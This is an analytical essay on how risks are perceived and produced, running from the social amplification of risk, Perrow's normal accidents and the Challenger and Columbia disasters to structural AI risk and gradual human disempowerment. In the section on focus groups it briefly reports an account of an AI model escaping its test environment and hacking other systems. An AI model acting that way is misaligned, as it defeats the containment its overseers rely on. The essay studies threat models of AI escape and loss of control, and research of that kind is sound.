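The social amplification of risk framework can hide conflicts between the theories it combines. Kasperson and colleagues argued that psychological and cultural explanations do not invalidate each other, and that each covers a different part of the public's experience. That is often true, but the explanations sometimes make different predictions. People who see the same coverage should react in similar ways if the cause is a mental shortcut that everyone shares, but divide along group lines if the cause is culture. Researchers who include both causes in one framework may never test which one explains the reactions.

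The word "amplification" is also a problem because it suggests that the original signal had a correct strength, presumably the experts' estimate. Kasperson and colleagues denied that there is any "true" risk separate from a socially distorted one, yet they described some public responses as inadequate.

HSE (2001), a report from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, judged the framework useful for raising research questions but not a coherent account of how different media affect people. Its research found that lay people combine news with personal experience and local knowledge instead of passively receiving what experts tell them. Researchers can still test individual links in the process. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a 2015 experiment in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk it conveyed grew as it travelled.

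### Why trust can matter more than content

Kasperson and colleagues observed that people judge a message and its source together. An independent scientist and a nuclear company can issue the same reassurance, and the public may believe only the scientist. This need not be a bias. Suppose that residents think there is a 10 percent chance that a local plant is dangerous. An inspector always declares a safe plant safe, and mistakenly declares one dangerous plant in ten safe. After the inspector declares this plant safe, residents should put the chance of danger at

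(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1.1 percent.

The plant's owner, however, would call it safe whatever its condition. After the owner's announcement the chance is

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 10 percent,

exactly what it was before. The two announcements can match word for word, but only the inspector's gives residents a reason to change their minds. The owner's incentives make the difference, so even this account of belief has a structural part.

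People who distrust the source of a reassurance can take it as a warning. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of regulators who announce that a contaminant in the water supply poses a very low risk compared with other risks. Residents may conclude that the regulators do not care about the people who will be harmed. Better statistics would not help in that case, because the residents are judging the regulators, but independent inspection or a share in the decision might.

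The public has little trust in companies that develop AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in which 42 percent thought AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they do. Warnings from these companies' leaders might be more credible than their reassurances, because a company seems to have little to gain by calling its own product dangerous. But people who suspect the warnings are hype may discount them too.

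*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes focus groups in which American conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions to scripts about AI. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, an episode known as the Hugging Face incident. Participants who heard this account found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

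Participants may have taken the incident as a signal of worse to come. The July and August results are only roughly comparable, though, because the August groups contained different people and the new script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropped a weak argument that AI makes people dumber. Engagious gives no sample sizes, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing the executives rather than adding the incident.

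### Changes in belief

Critics of warnings about extinction have long argued that these warnings distract people from the harm AI already does, and that this suits technology companies. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether the warnings distract people in three online experiments. They published their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

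Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines with short introductions about extinction and other catastrophes, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

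The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so some results would look significant by chance. The adjusted *P* values correct for this, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered significant.

| Belief | Scale | Experiment | Change in points | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
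| | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms have a large impact | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible, but the rise of 0.28 points was only 7 percent of the five-point scale's range. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose. The exception was in May, when participants rated the impact of present harms lower, though the drop narrowly missed the threshold. The drop did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. The June figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which is compatible with a small drop but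 not with one as large as in May.

These findings cover only what people believe just after reading some headlines. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about policies and a petition, but their article reports only the results on beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people humanise AI, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a ministry with one AI team may have to choose which of two dangers to work on, even if every voter worries about both.

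Longer exposure may change beliefs more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median attendee put the probability of an existential catastrophe, if advanced AI develops unimpeded, at 50 percent beforehand and 70 percent afterwards. Attendees who knew the least about the subject changed their estimates the most. The study had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such an event and already put the risk at 50 percent are unlike the general public.

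The choice of argument matters as well as the length of the message. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* compared several arguments for AI risk. The appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the danger. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control did best, ahead of arguments about dangerous new agents.

### Changes in stated policy support

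People can support a policy without accepting the most alarming reason for it. Participants in Engagious's July groups backed six measures, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch," whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general. If the wider public responds similarly, campaigners may not need to persuade people that extinction is likely before asking them to support safety rules.

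AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also found broad support for AI oversight. The June poll asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between policies for advanced AI, usually with the strongest objection to each policy beside it. Mandatory safety standards beat every alternative, including no regulation, and support for oversight persisted when the institute changed how it framed the questions.

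Messages can still change such support. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a preregistered experiment on 2,142 Americans, some of whom read positive messages about AI's effect on the environment. The messages made people more optimistic about this effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI-based technology. This is compatible with the poll, which shows which option has the most support, while the experiment measures changes in the level of support. Neither shows how many supporters would act on their views.

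### Political action

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy organisations, wanted to know which messages would make people act. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw four random messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling, 15 times over. The researchers call this maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, a message's score is

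(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown.

Participants saw each message about 3,500 times in all. Jobs scored highest and children also did well, while existential risk scored lowest overall and was last or second to last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI.

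Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their method does not support a claim that strong. Each choice produced one winner and one loser, so some theme had to come last even if all six would move people. Without a control group, the scores cannot show whether a message about extinction works better than no message. The survey also did not record whether people acted. It asked them which messages would make them more likely to act, and people are not always good judges of that. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

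A British trial from March 2026 came closer to measuring action. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, extinction scored 14, the lowest. The extinction result agrees with the American survey, but the result for jobs, which scored only 58, does not. The two studies differed in country and method, and the American survey had no environmental theme.

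More than a quarter of the participants in the British trial went on to sign a real petition for AI regulation, which is an action, though an easy one. The figure covers everyone in the trial, so it does not show whether those who read about extinction signed less often.

The same post also gives examples from outside experiments. About 300 people joined a London protest in February 2026 by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison favours the petition, because signing takes far less time than marching. The townspeople also had a particular building to oppose and a decision they could hope to change.

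Warnings about extinction may work better on politicians than on crowds. According to the post, a three-person team at ControlAI, another campaign group, used them to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. But the campaign was not an experiment, and the politicians might have responded equally well to a message about jobs or children.

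## How organisations and institutions produce risk

Studies of risk perception and risk communication mostly examine the people who might reject a technology. The sociologists Freudenburg and Pastor objected that researchers kept asking what makes people reject certain technologies and rarely asked what makes industry develop technologies that people reject. They considered both questions legitimate. If residents oppose a nuclear waste site wherever anyone proposes one, the trouble may lie with the sites as much as with the residents, and a researcher who surveys only residents will not discover this. Officials and companies had usually defined the problem as public irrationality before sociologists began studying it.

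Freudenburg and Pastor wanted researchers to examine companies and agencies as closely as they had examined the public. They relied on the principle of differential interests, which Freudenburg and a colleague had proposed in 1985. According to this principle, people in a particular social position tend to act in what they see as their own best interests. An engineer at a reactor company and a homeowner beside the planned reactor can both be honest and still favour opposite conclusions when the evidence is doubtful, and anyone else in their positions would probably favour the same conclusions.

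### Regulators under uneven pressure

In the older view of regulation, a facility was either safe or dangerous, and the agency's job was to draw the line between the two. Risk analysis replaced this line with a range of probabilities, within which the evidence can support many different limits. People who would live beside the facility want a strict limit, and the companies that would have to comply want a loose one.

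Companies can lobby all year, while shortages of time, money and staff make it harder for regulators to enforce rules vigorously. Public scrutiny is the main opposing pressure, so rules and enforcement tend to weaken when the public stops paying attention. This can happen without bribery. Freudenburg and Pastor guess that for every agency an industry has clearly captured, dozens of others just give economic interests the benefit of the doubt.

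In *Nothing Recedes Like Success*, Freudenburg (1992) describes a similar imbalance in science. If an agency estimates the risk of an oil terminal, the oil industry can pay scientists to find errors that made the estimate too high. Local opponents, who raise money through bake sales and car washes, can rarely pay anyone to find errors that made it too low. The final estimate may therefore be too low even if the analysts were unbiased.

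Freudenburg and Pastor suggest that these pressures produce a cycle. An agency that the public trusts can relax its rules, which makes an accident more likely. An accident brings criticism and reduces trust. The agency can respond by tightening the rules, but it can also make a show of concern or dismiss its critics as emotional and ill-informed. An agency may therefore have structural reasons for blaming the public's psychology.

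They offered the cycle as a hypothesis and called for tests of it. The evidence they cite is only suggestive. Kurt Finsterbusch reviewed cases of toxic waste contamination and found 19 in which citizens had alerted officials to the problem. In 18 of the 19, the citizens judged the officials' response inadequate. The citizens were not neutral, and agencies may perform worse than usual in cases that citizens have to report themselves.

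### Normal accidents

Weak regulation helps explain why a dangerous plant is allowed to operate, but not how it fails. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident at Three Mile Island and found that neither engineers nor social scientists had a coherent theory of accidents. He proposed one in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that serious accidents are inevitable in technologies that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling.

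A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators do not foresee. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage, so a fault in one can disrupt the other. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end.

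A system is tightly coupled if its processes cannot wait and must run in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes. A failure can then spread before anyone stops it. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, gives examples of all four combinations:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
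| Loosely coupled | Post offices, most manufacturing | Universities |

A university is complex, but if a teacher falls ill it can find another or move the class. A dam is simple enough for engineers to understand what has gone wrong, though they may be unable to stop it. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book for people who work on patient safety, applies the same distinction to medicine. It describes many healthcare organisations as complex, but only hospitals as also tightly coupled.

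At Three Mile Island in 1979, four failures happened together. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, because the designers had not realised that pockets of steam could affect the instruments. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made the accident worse. More than half of the core melted. The rest might have melted too, releasing large amounts of radioactivity, if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not worked out what was happening.

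Critics blamed the operators, but better training would have helped only if the trainers had foreseen this combination of failures. Extra safety devices are only a partial answer, since each is another part that can fail. Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers, because an organisation can hardly centralise control and give operators freedom at the same time. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time for discussion, while complexity requires freedom for the operators on the spot because only they can make sense of small, strange failures.

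Perrow's remedies are to redesign the most dangerous systems, make them smaller, move them away from cities or abandon them, all of which cost money. The American nuclear industry took a small reactor design from the navy and scaled it up to make electricity more cheaply, while Canada's reactors were reportedly safer but much less efficient. The complexity and coupling that make accidents inevitable result partly from economic choices.

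An inevitable accident can still be rare. Suppose that each of 100 plants independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an accident every year. Over 30 years, any single plant would probably avoid one, but the chance that all 100 would is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. This makes the theory hard to refute, because it predicts that a single plant will usually have a long safe record.

The theory also covers fewer disasters than its reputation suggests. Perrow excludes the Chernobyl explosion, the gas leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill because he attributes them to large, avoidable mistakes. He explains avoidable accidents partly by pressure to produce and partly by investigations that blame operators rather than managers and designers. Firms can also pass the cost of accidents on to others. One reinsurance company found that it could earn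 more by moving premiums between currencies than by choosing safe properties to insure, so it cut its inspection staff and accepted riskier buildings. Fires and explosions increased, but the currency profits more than covered the claims.

Even Three Mile Island is imperfect evidence for Perrow's view that an accident would eventually have happened however hard the company had tried to prevent one. He writes that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard, so the accident cannot show what would have happened if they had.

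### Organisations that rarely fail

Other researchers studied organisations that run hazardous technology, such as aircraft carriers, with few accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, summarises this work on "high-reliability organisations". These organisations treat small irregularities as warnings, and they investigate failures to improve the system rather than to punish someone. They value maintenance and have people check one another's work. Everyone is responsible for noticing problems, but it is clear who makes each decision.

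Freudenburg infers from aircraft carriers that most people do better when a system forces them to stay attentive, even if the work is tense. By contrast, the operator in the Tempe crash had to watch for long periods with almost nothing to do.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared normal accident theory with high-reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, Sagan found that normal accident theory explained them better. Training was ineffective, organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and production pressures, "macho" values and the interests of particular groups took priority over safety. Sagan later argued that backup systems may do more harm than good.

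Sagan also added two causes to Perrow's theory. The psychological cause is bounded rationality, meaning the limits on what people can notice and work out, and the structural cause is group interests.

This account of the contest comes from the winning side. A near miss can also support either theory, since the safeguards almost failed but held. The two sides also started from different kinds of cases, Perrow from an accident and his opponents from successes. Comparing many plants would be fairer, and Perrow reports that a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker, which measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants, supported his theory. He found less support in the computer failures of 1 January 2000, which stayed isolated, and took this as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

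The two schools still disagree about whether extra controls make a complex system safer or only more complex. Kroll and colleagues side with Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher who argues that controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against it. She prefers a redesign that removes the hazard, and Perrow recommends something similar.

### The normalisation of deviance

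On 28 January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger at 36°F (2°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C) because of the O-rings, rubber seals that stop hot gas escaping between sections of the booster. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The shuttle disintegrated 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members.

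When the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the original records of the Challenger disaster, she found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedures. She had expected to find misconduct, she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, because the official report made it look as though NASA had "amoral, calculating managers". She also found that the commission that investigated the accident had not understood the technical language NASA's managers used.

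Vaughan's 1996 explanation is the normalisation of deviance, in which people in an organisation come to accept departures from what they once considered safe. Hot gas had been eroding the shuttle's O-rings for years. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes why this did not alarm the engineers. After a flight with damage, the next might have little or none, which persuaded them that they had fixed the problem. When the damage was outside the range they had come to accept, the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually erosion became so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

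Each safe return strengthened the belief that the O-rings were an acceptable risk. But NASA's 24 safe shuttle missions before Challenger's last were weak evidence that flying was safe. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been (24/25)²⁴, or about 38 percent.

NASA's structure helped the belief survive. The agency depended on Congress for money and needed to keep to its launch schedule. It stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for a thorough study of a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers relied on the project engineers' own analysis. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for funding and could not run independent tests, and an outside safety panel visited only occasionally.

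Freudenburg offers a simpler account of why warnings fail to reach the top. If each person learns about a problem only from the person directly below, and the correlation between what the two know is 0.7, the correlation falls to 0.7² = 0.49 after two steps up the hierarchy and 0.7⁷ = 0.08 after seven. Bad news may be even less likely to reach the top, because supervisors dislike hearing about problems without acceptable solutions.

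Vaughan disagrees in part. She writes that everyone at NASA knew about the erosion and its history, so nobody had hidden it. Senior officials did not learn how serious the erosion was because the engineers who reported to them had classed it as safe.

In Vaughan's account, budgets, schedules and reporting lines therefore created risk by changing how dangerous everyone thought the O-rings were. They affected which tests the engineers ran and what their superiors learned. NASA then acted on that judgement of the danger, without anyone having to decide that keeping to the schedule was worth seven lives. PSNet's *Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) compares the normalisation of deviance to status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are.

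Vaughan's theory of the accident is partly structural and partly psychological. Less pressure to launch might have prevented the accident by giving the engineers time to study the erosion properly. A correct view of the danger might also have prevented it, even under the same pressure, because NASA would probably have stopped flying, as it did for the fuel duct.

The final decision fits the theory less well, since some engineers did see the danger. In Vaughan's account, they lacked the data to persuade managers that the launch was unsafe. Kroll and colleagues put more weight on the pressures at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which kept the warnings from stopping the launch. The two explanations are compatible, because data from cold launches was scarce and managers who wanted to launch had a reason to demand more of it from the engineers who objected.

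#### A second shuttle

In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and another seven people. Insulating foam had broken off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing, and the shuttle disintegrated when it re-entered the atmosphere. Vaughan (2006) recounts in *NASA Revisited* that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission and that NASA had repeatedly called this an acceptable risk. While Columbia was in orbit, worried engineers asked for satellite images of the damage. Managers refused because they had concluded, without adequate data, that the damage would only require repairs after landing.

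After Challenger, NASA transferred or retired the managers it held responsible and rewrote many procedures. But its safety offices still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. Replacing the people without fully changing their situation did not prevent a similar accident, which supports a structural explanation.

Vaughan worked on the Columbia investigation and wrote a chapter of its report, so the report's agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation. Two accidents at one agency also reveal little about how often normalisation leads to disaster. Many organisations probably come to accept flaws that never hurt anyone, and nobody investigates those cases.

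### Plans that reassure without protecting

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. At least five contingency plans were in effect. The sociologist Lee Clarke, whose work Freudenburg describes, found that every plan assumed that equipment would be ready and that companies and agencies would start coordinating almost immediately. But the barge that was supposed to carry the equipment was in dry dock, and Alyeska, the oil companies' joint pipeline operator, had disbanded its emergency response team in 1982. The most effective response in the first days came from local fishermen, who found floating barriers in Norway, had them shipped over and used them to protect fish hatcheries.

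Clarke considered the plans almost entirely symbolic. Regulators had approved them, and they made observers think safeguards were in place, but they provided little real safety. He later called such plans "fantasy documents". Other examples are plans to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear meltdown and to protect Americans from an all-out nuclear war. Organisations with no experience of a disaster extrapolate from minor incidents, and the resulting plan helps them win permission for a risky activity.

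The Alaskan case is stronger evidence of a symbolic plan than failure alone, since any plan can fail. The organisations had a warning from earlier drills, which had gone badly and in some cases were close to being disasters themselves, yet they were no better prepared for the real spill.

This neglect became easier as more than 8,000 tankers entered and left the port without a catastrophe, and the Coast Guard cut its local radar staff from 60 to 36. Freudenburg calls this pattern the atrophy of vigilance. People become bored and complacent when nothing goes wrong, and managers under pressure to save money see safety spending as waste until there is an accident. A symbolic plan can make the problem worse by persuading regulators and the public that they no longer need to watch closely.

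### Preconditions of an AI disaster

Kroll and colleagues' July 2026 review applies this research to AI. The AUC in the title means "area under the curve", a common score for how well a model sorts cases into categories. They argue that a system with a high score can still be unsafe, because safety also depends on the people and organisations that use it. They are concerned with systems already in use and reject the focus on existential risk from hypothetical future ones.

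They list six preconditions of disaster, and treat poor risk perception and incentives as separate items:

| Precondition | Past cases | How it appears in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl, the submarine USS Scorpion | Companies talk of an "AI race" and release products quickly |
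| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Companies sideline research on harm |
| Safe parts in an unsafe system | Chernobyl, cybersecurity incidents | Developers rely on filters and certified models |
| Shifting responsibility | Uber's Tempe crash, Air France 447, Chernobyl | Providers leave users to catch the errors |

One example of poor perception is a healthcare model that selected high-risk patients for extra care. The developers used the cost of a patient's past care to measure how ill the patient was. Black Americans spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers missed this problem even though they had been explicitly worried about bias. An older example is the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s while overconfident operators and regulators discounted the incidents.

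Boeing is the main example of how incentives produce risk. When it added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX 8, business pressure led it to suppress many safety activities. It told regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence that it was safe, although the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. Two fatal crashes followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

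In other cases it is harder to separate perception from incentives. Kroll and colleagues name incentives as one reason why organisations underestimate risk. They use the 2008 financial crisis as an example of poor perception, but they explain it by saying that new financial products gave people a reason to hide risk. At Silicon Valley Bank, a test by the risk department showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. Because the bank wanted to grow, the department then changed the assumptions in its model, which distorted its measurement of the risk. About two and a half years later, rising rates forced the bank to sell bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

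Some of the classifications are also debatable. Kroll and colleagues present Chernobyl as a disaster in which the parts worked as designed. They rely partly on the operators, who insisted that they had followed procedure but had an obvious reason to say so. Perrow blames large mistakes, and Freudenburg cites press reports that the plant was running with important safety systems disabled.

Kroll and colleagues add that the Uber operator in the Tempe crash was charged with negligent homicide. They call her a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails.

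The list is more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting disasters. Kroll and colleagues chose most of their cases because something had gone wrong, and they do not compare them with organisations that had the same faults but no disaster. Most of their AI entries are practices rather than accidents.

Distinguishing errors of perception from bad incentives helps in choosing a remedy. The healthcare developers might have caught their mistake if someone had checked what spending measured. At Boeing, a critic would also have needed the power to delay the aircraft. Experiments with teams suggest that an appointed devil's advocate has little effect when everyone else regards the role as a formality.

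Google and other large internet companies use a remedy that changes both. Their leaders agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of downtime a service may have. If a service exceeds it, engineers can delay new features. Measuring downtime keeps managers informed about the risk, and the agreed limit makes it easier to put reliability ahead of a launch. Leaders can override the limit, but the companies deliberately make this difficult. They accept the arrangement because downtime is bad for business. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety would cost a company more than it gains, the limit has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

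## What structural risk from AI means

Studies of shuttles, reactors and tankers mostly explain how one organisation and its overseers come to run something dangerous. AI may also create danger through the way many organisations react to one another, even if each runs its own systems well. Writers on AI policy call this structural risk, which is risk arising from how AI and its social, economic and political environment shape each other.

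Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a structural perspective in 2019 because most discussion of AI risk recognised only accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse is harm from a person who uses AI unethically. Both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies such as clearer algorithms, ethical guidelines and punishment. They compare AI with the European railways of 1914, which worked as designed and which nobody misused. Interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped to start and widen the First World War.

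AI changes the environment in which people make decisions, for example by making cyberattacks easier relative to defence, or by making it more profitable to replace workers and collect personal data. That environment in turn changes how people build and use AI. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thought his country would adopt fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. He knew that such weapons could fail, but a rival's decision to adopt them could make the risk seem necessary.

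### The test of one agent

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of imagining a more careful person in the same position assumes that the risk would often stay about the same if one agent behaved better. They compare this to an avalanche. A particular skier may set it off, but asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful. Google DeepMind applies nearly the same test in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, which nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or correcting one system's goals or safety controls.

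The test is harder to apply when its answer depends on whether the agent would stay careful. The danger may drop sharply if the agent is certain to do so, but it may not drop at all if the agent would give in to the pressure or lose out to someone less careful.

### Pressure to strike first

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, so countries hide their missiles and submarines or protect them in bunkers. AI could help a rival find these weapons by processing far more sensor data. A government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early in a crisis, even if it wants only to defend itself.

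Suppose a leader expects their country to suffer 100 units of harm if the rival strikes first, *W* units if their own country does, and none if there is peace. If the leader thinks the rival will strike with probability *q*, the expected harm from waiting is 100*q*, so striking first looks better when *q* is greater than *W*/100. While both sides' weapons are well hidden, the rival can retaliate almost as hard as it could attack, so *W* might be 95, and the leader would have to be more than 95 percent sure of an attack. If AI exposes most of the rival's weapons, *W* might fall to 40, and a probability just over 40 percent would be enough. Each leader can also see that the other's threshold has fallen, which is a reason to raise *q*.

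A more patient leader on one side would not remove this pressure, because the weapons would still be exposed and the rival could not be sure the patience would last. AI would have raised the risk of war even if no AI weapon was used in the fighting. But the case does not fully pass the test, because with only two sides, a leader who would never strike first removes one of the two ways the war could begin. One government can also, on its own, make its weapons harder to find, which leaves the rival with less to gain from an attack.

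Kilian (2024) notes in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* that the mere suspicion that a country can destroy a rival's arsenal could upset deterrence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves were unsure how plausible the whole scenario was.

### A single reckless laboratory

Suppose ten laboratories each release a powerful AI model. Nine of the models have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the tenth, from a reckless laboratory, has a 10 percent chance. If the chances are independent, the total risk is

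1 − 0.9 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 10.8 percent.

If the reckless laboratory became as careful as the others, the total would fall to 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 percent. One agent accounts for most of the danger, so the risk is not structural. It would look more structural if each of the ten models had a 1 percent chance, because making one laboratory as careful as the nine in the first example would lower the total only from 9.6 to 8.7 percent.

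These figures assume that the other laboratories do not react. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If the reckless laboratory reformed, its customers and investors might move to another that promised faster releases and took the same risks, which would return the total to 10.8 percent. So whether a reckless laboratory is a structural problem depends on how easily another could take its place.

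Competition is only one structural cause of risk. The *International AI Safety Report* also points out that many harms from AI fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, such as the victims of fake intimate images. Even a company with no rivals would have too little financial reason to prevent these harms.

### Losing influence without an accident

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that could happen without an accident, misuse or an AI system trying to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests both because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national output goes to labour. Governments need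 taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers, who might refuse orders.

AI could remove this dependence if it did most work better and more cheaply than people. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to those that did not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is true of some states funded by oil. People might remain rich for a while as their influence shrank, but later they might struggle to afford land and energy because AI systems could use both more profitably.

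Protecting people in one area, such as the economy, can weaken them in another, such as politics. For example, a government might tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. That would replace lost wages, but citizens would then rely on the government for income, and the government would no longer need them for tax revenue.

Gradual disempowerment is a clearer example of structural risk than the nuclear case or the reckless laboratory. An executive who keeps humans in charge changes only one firm, and perhaps only until that firm fails. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and does not attribute it to any single agent or event.

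But many agents together may be able to reduce a risk that none of them can reduce alone. Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI's autonomy, taxes on AI revenue and faster democratic procedures, supported by international coordination. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get around a limit the more money it costs them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the scenario unlikely because, in it, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that all the scenario's feedback strengthens the danger, whereas people who see a threat coming may organise against it and reverse the trend. Their response would depend as much on how they interpret AI as on what it does to them.

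This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance. They argue that companies could use their growing wealth to shape politics and public opinion, and that AI surveillance could make protest ineffective. These are reasons resistance might fail, but they aren't evidence that it would. Jedlička's evidence is also indirect, since he uses cases from the history of technology as loose analogies. It is still unclear how strong the opposition would be.

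### The dispute over the category

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger (2023), who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued against dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. He thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He expects companies to release dangerous systems recklessly unless regulation stops them, because they gain the benefits while others bear much of the risk. He objects to calling the result an accident because that suggests nobody could have foreseen it, which he thinks excuses people who should have known better, and to calling it misuse because that suggests somebody wanted the harm, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

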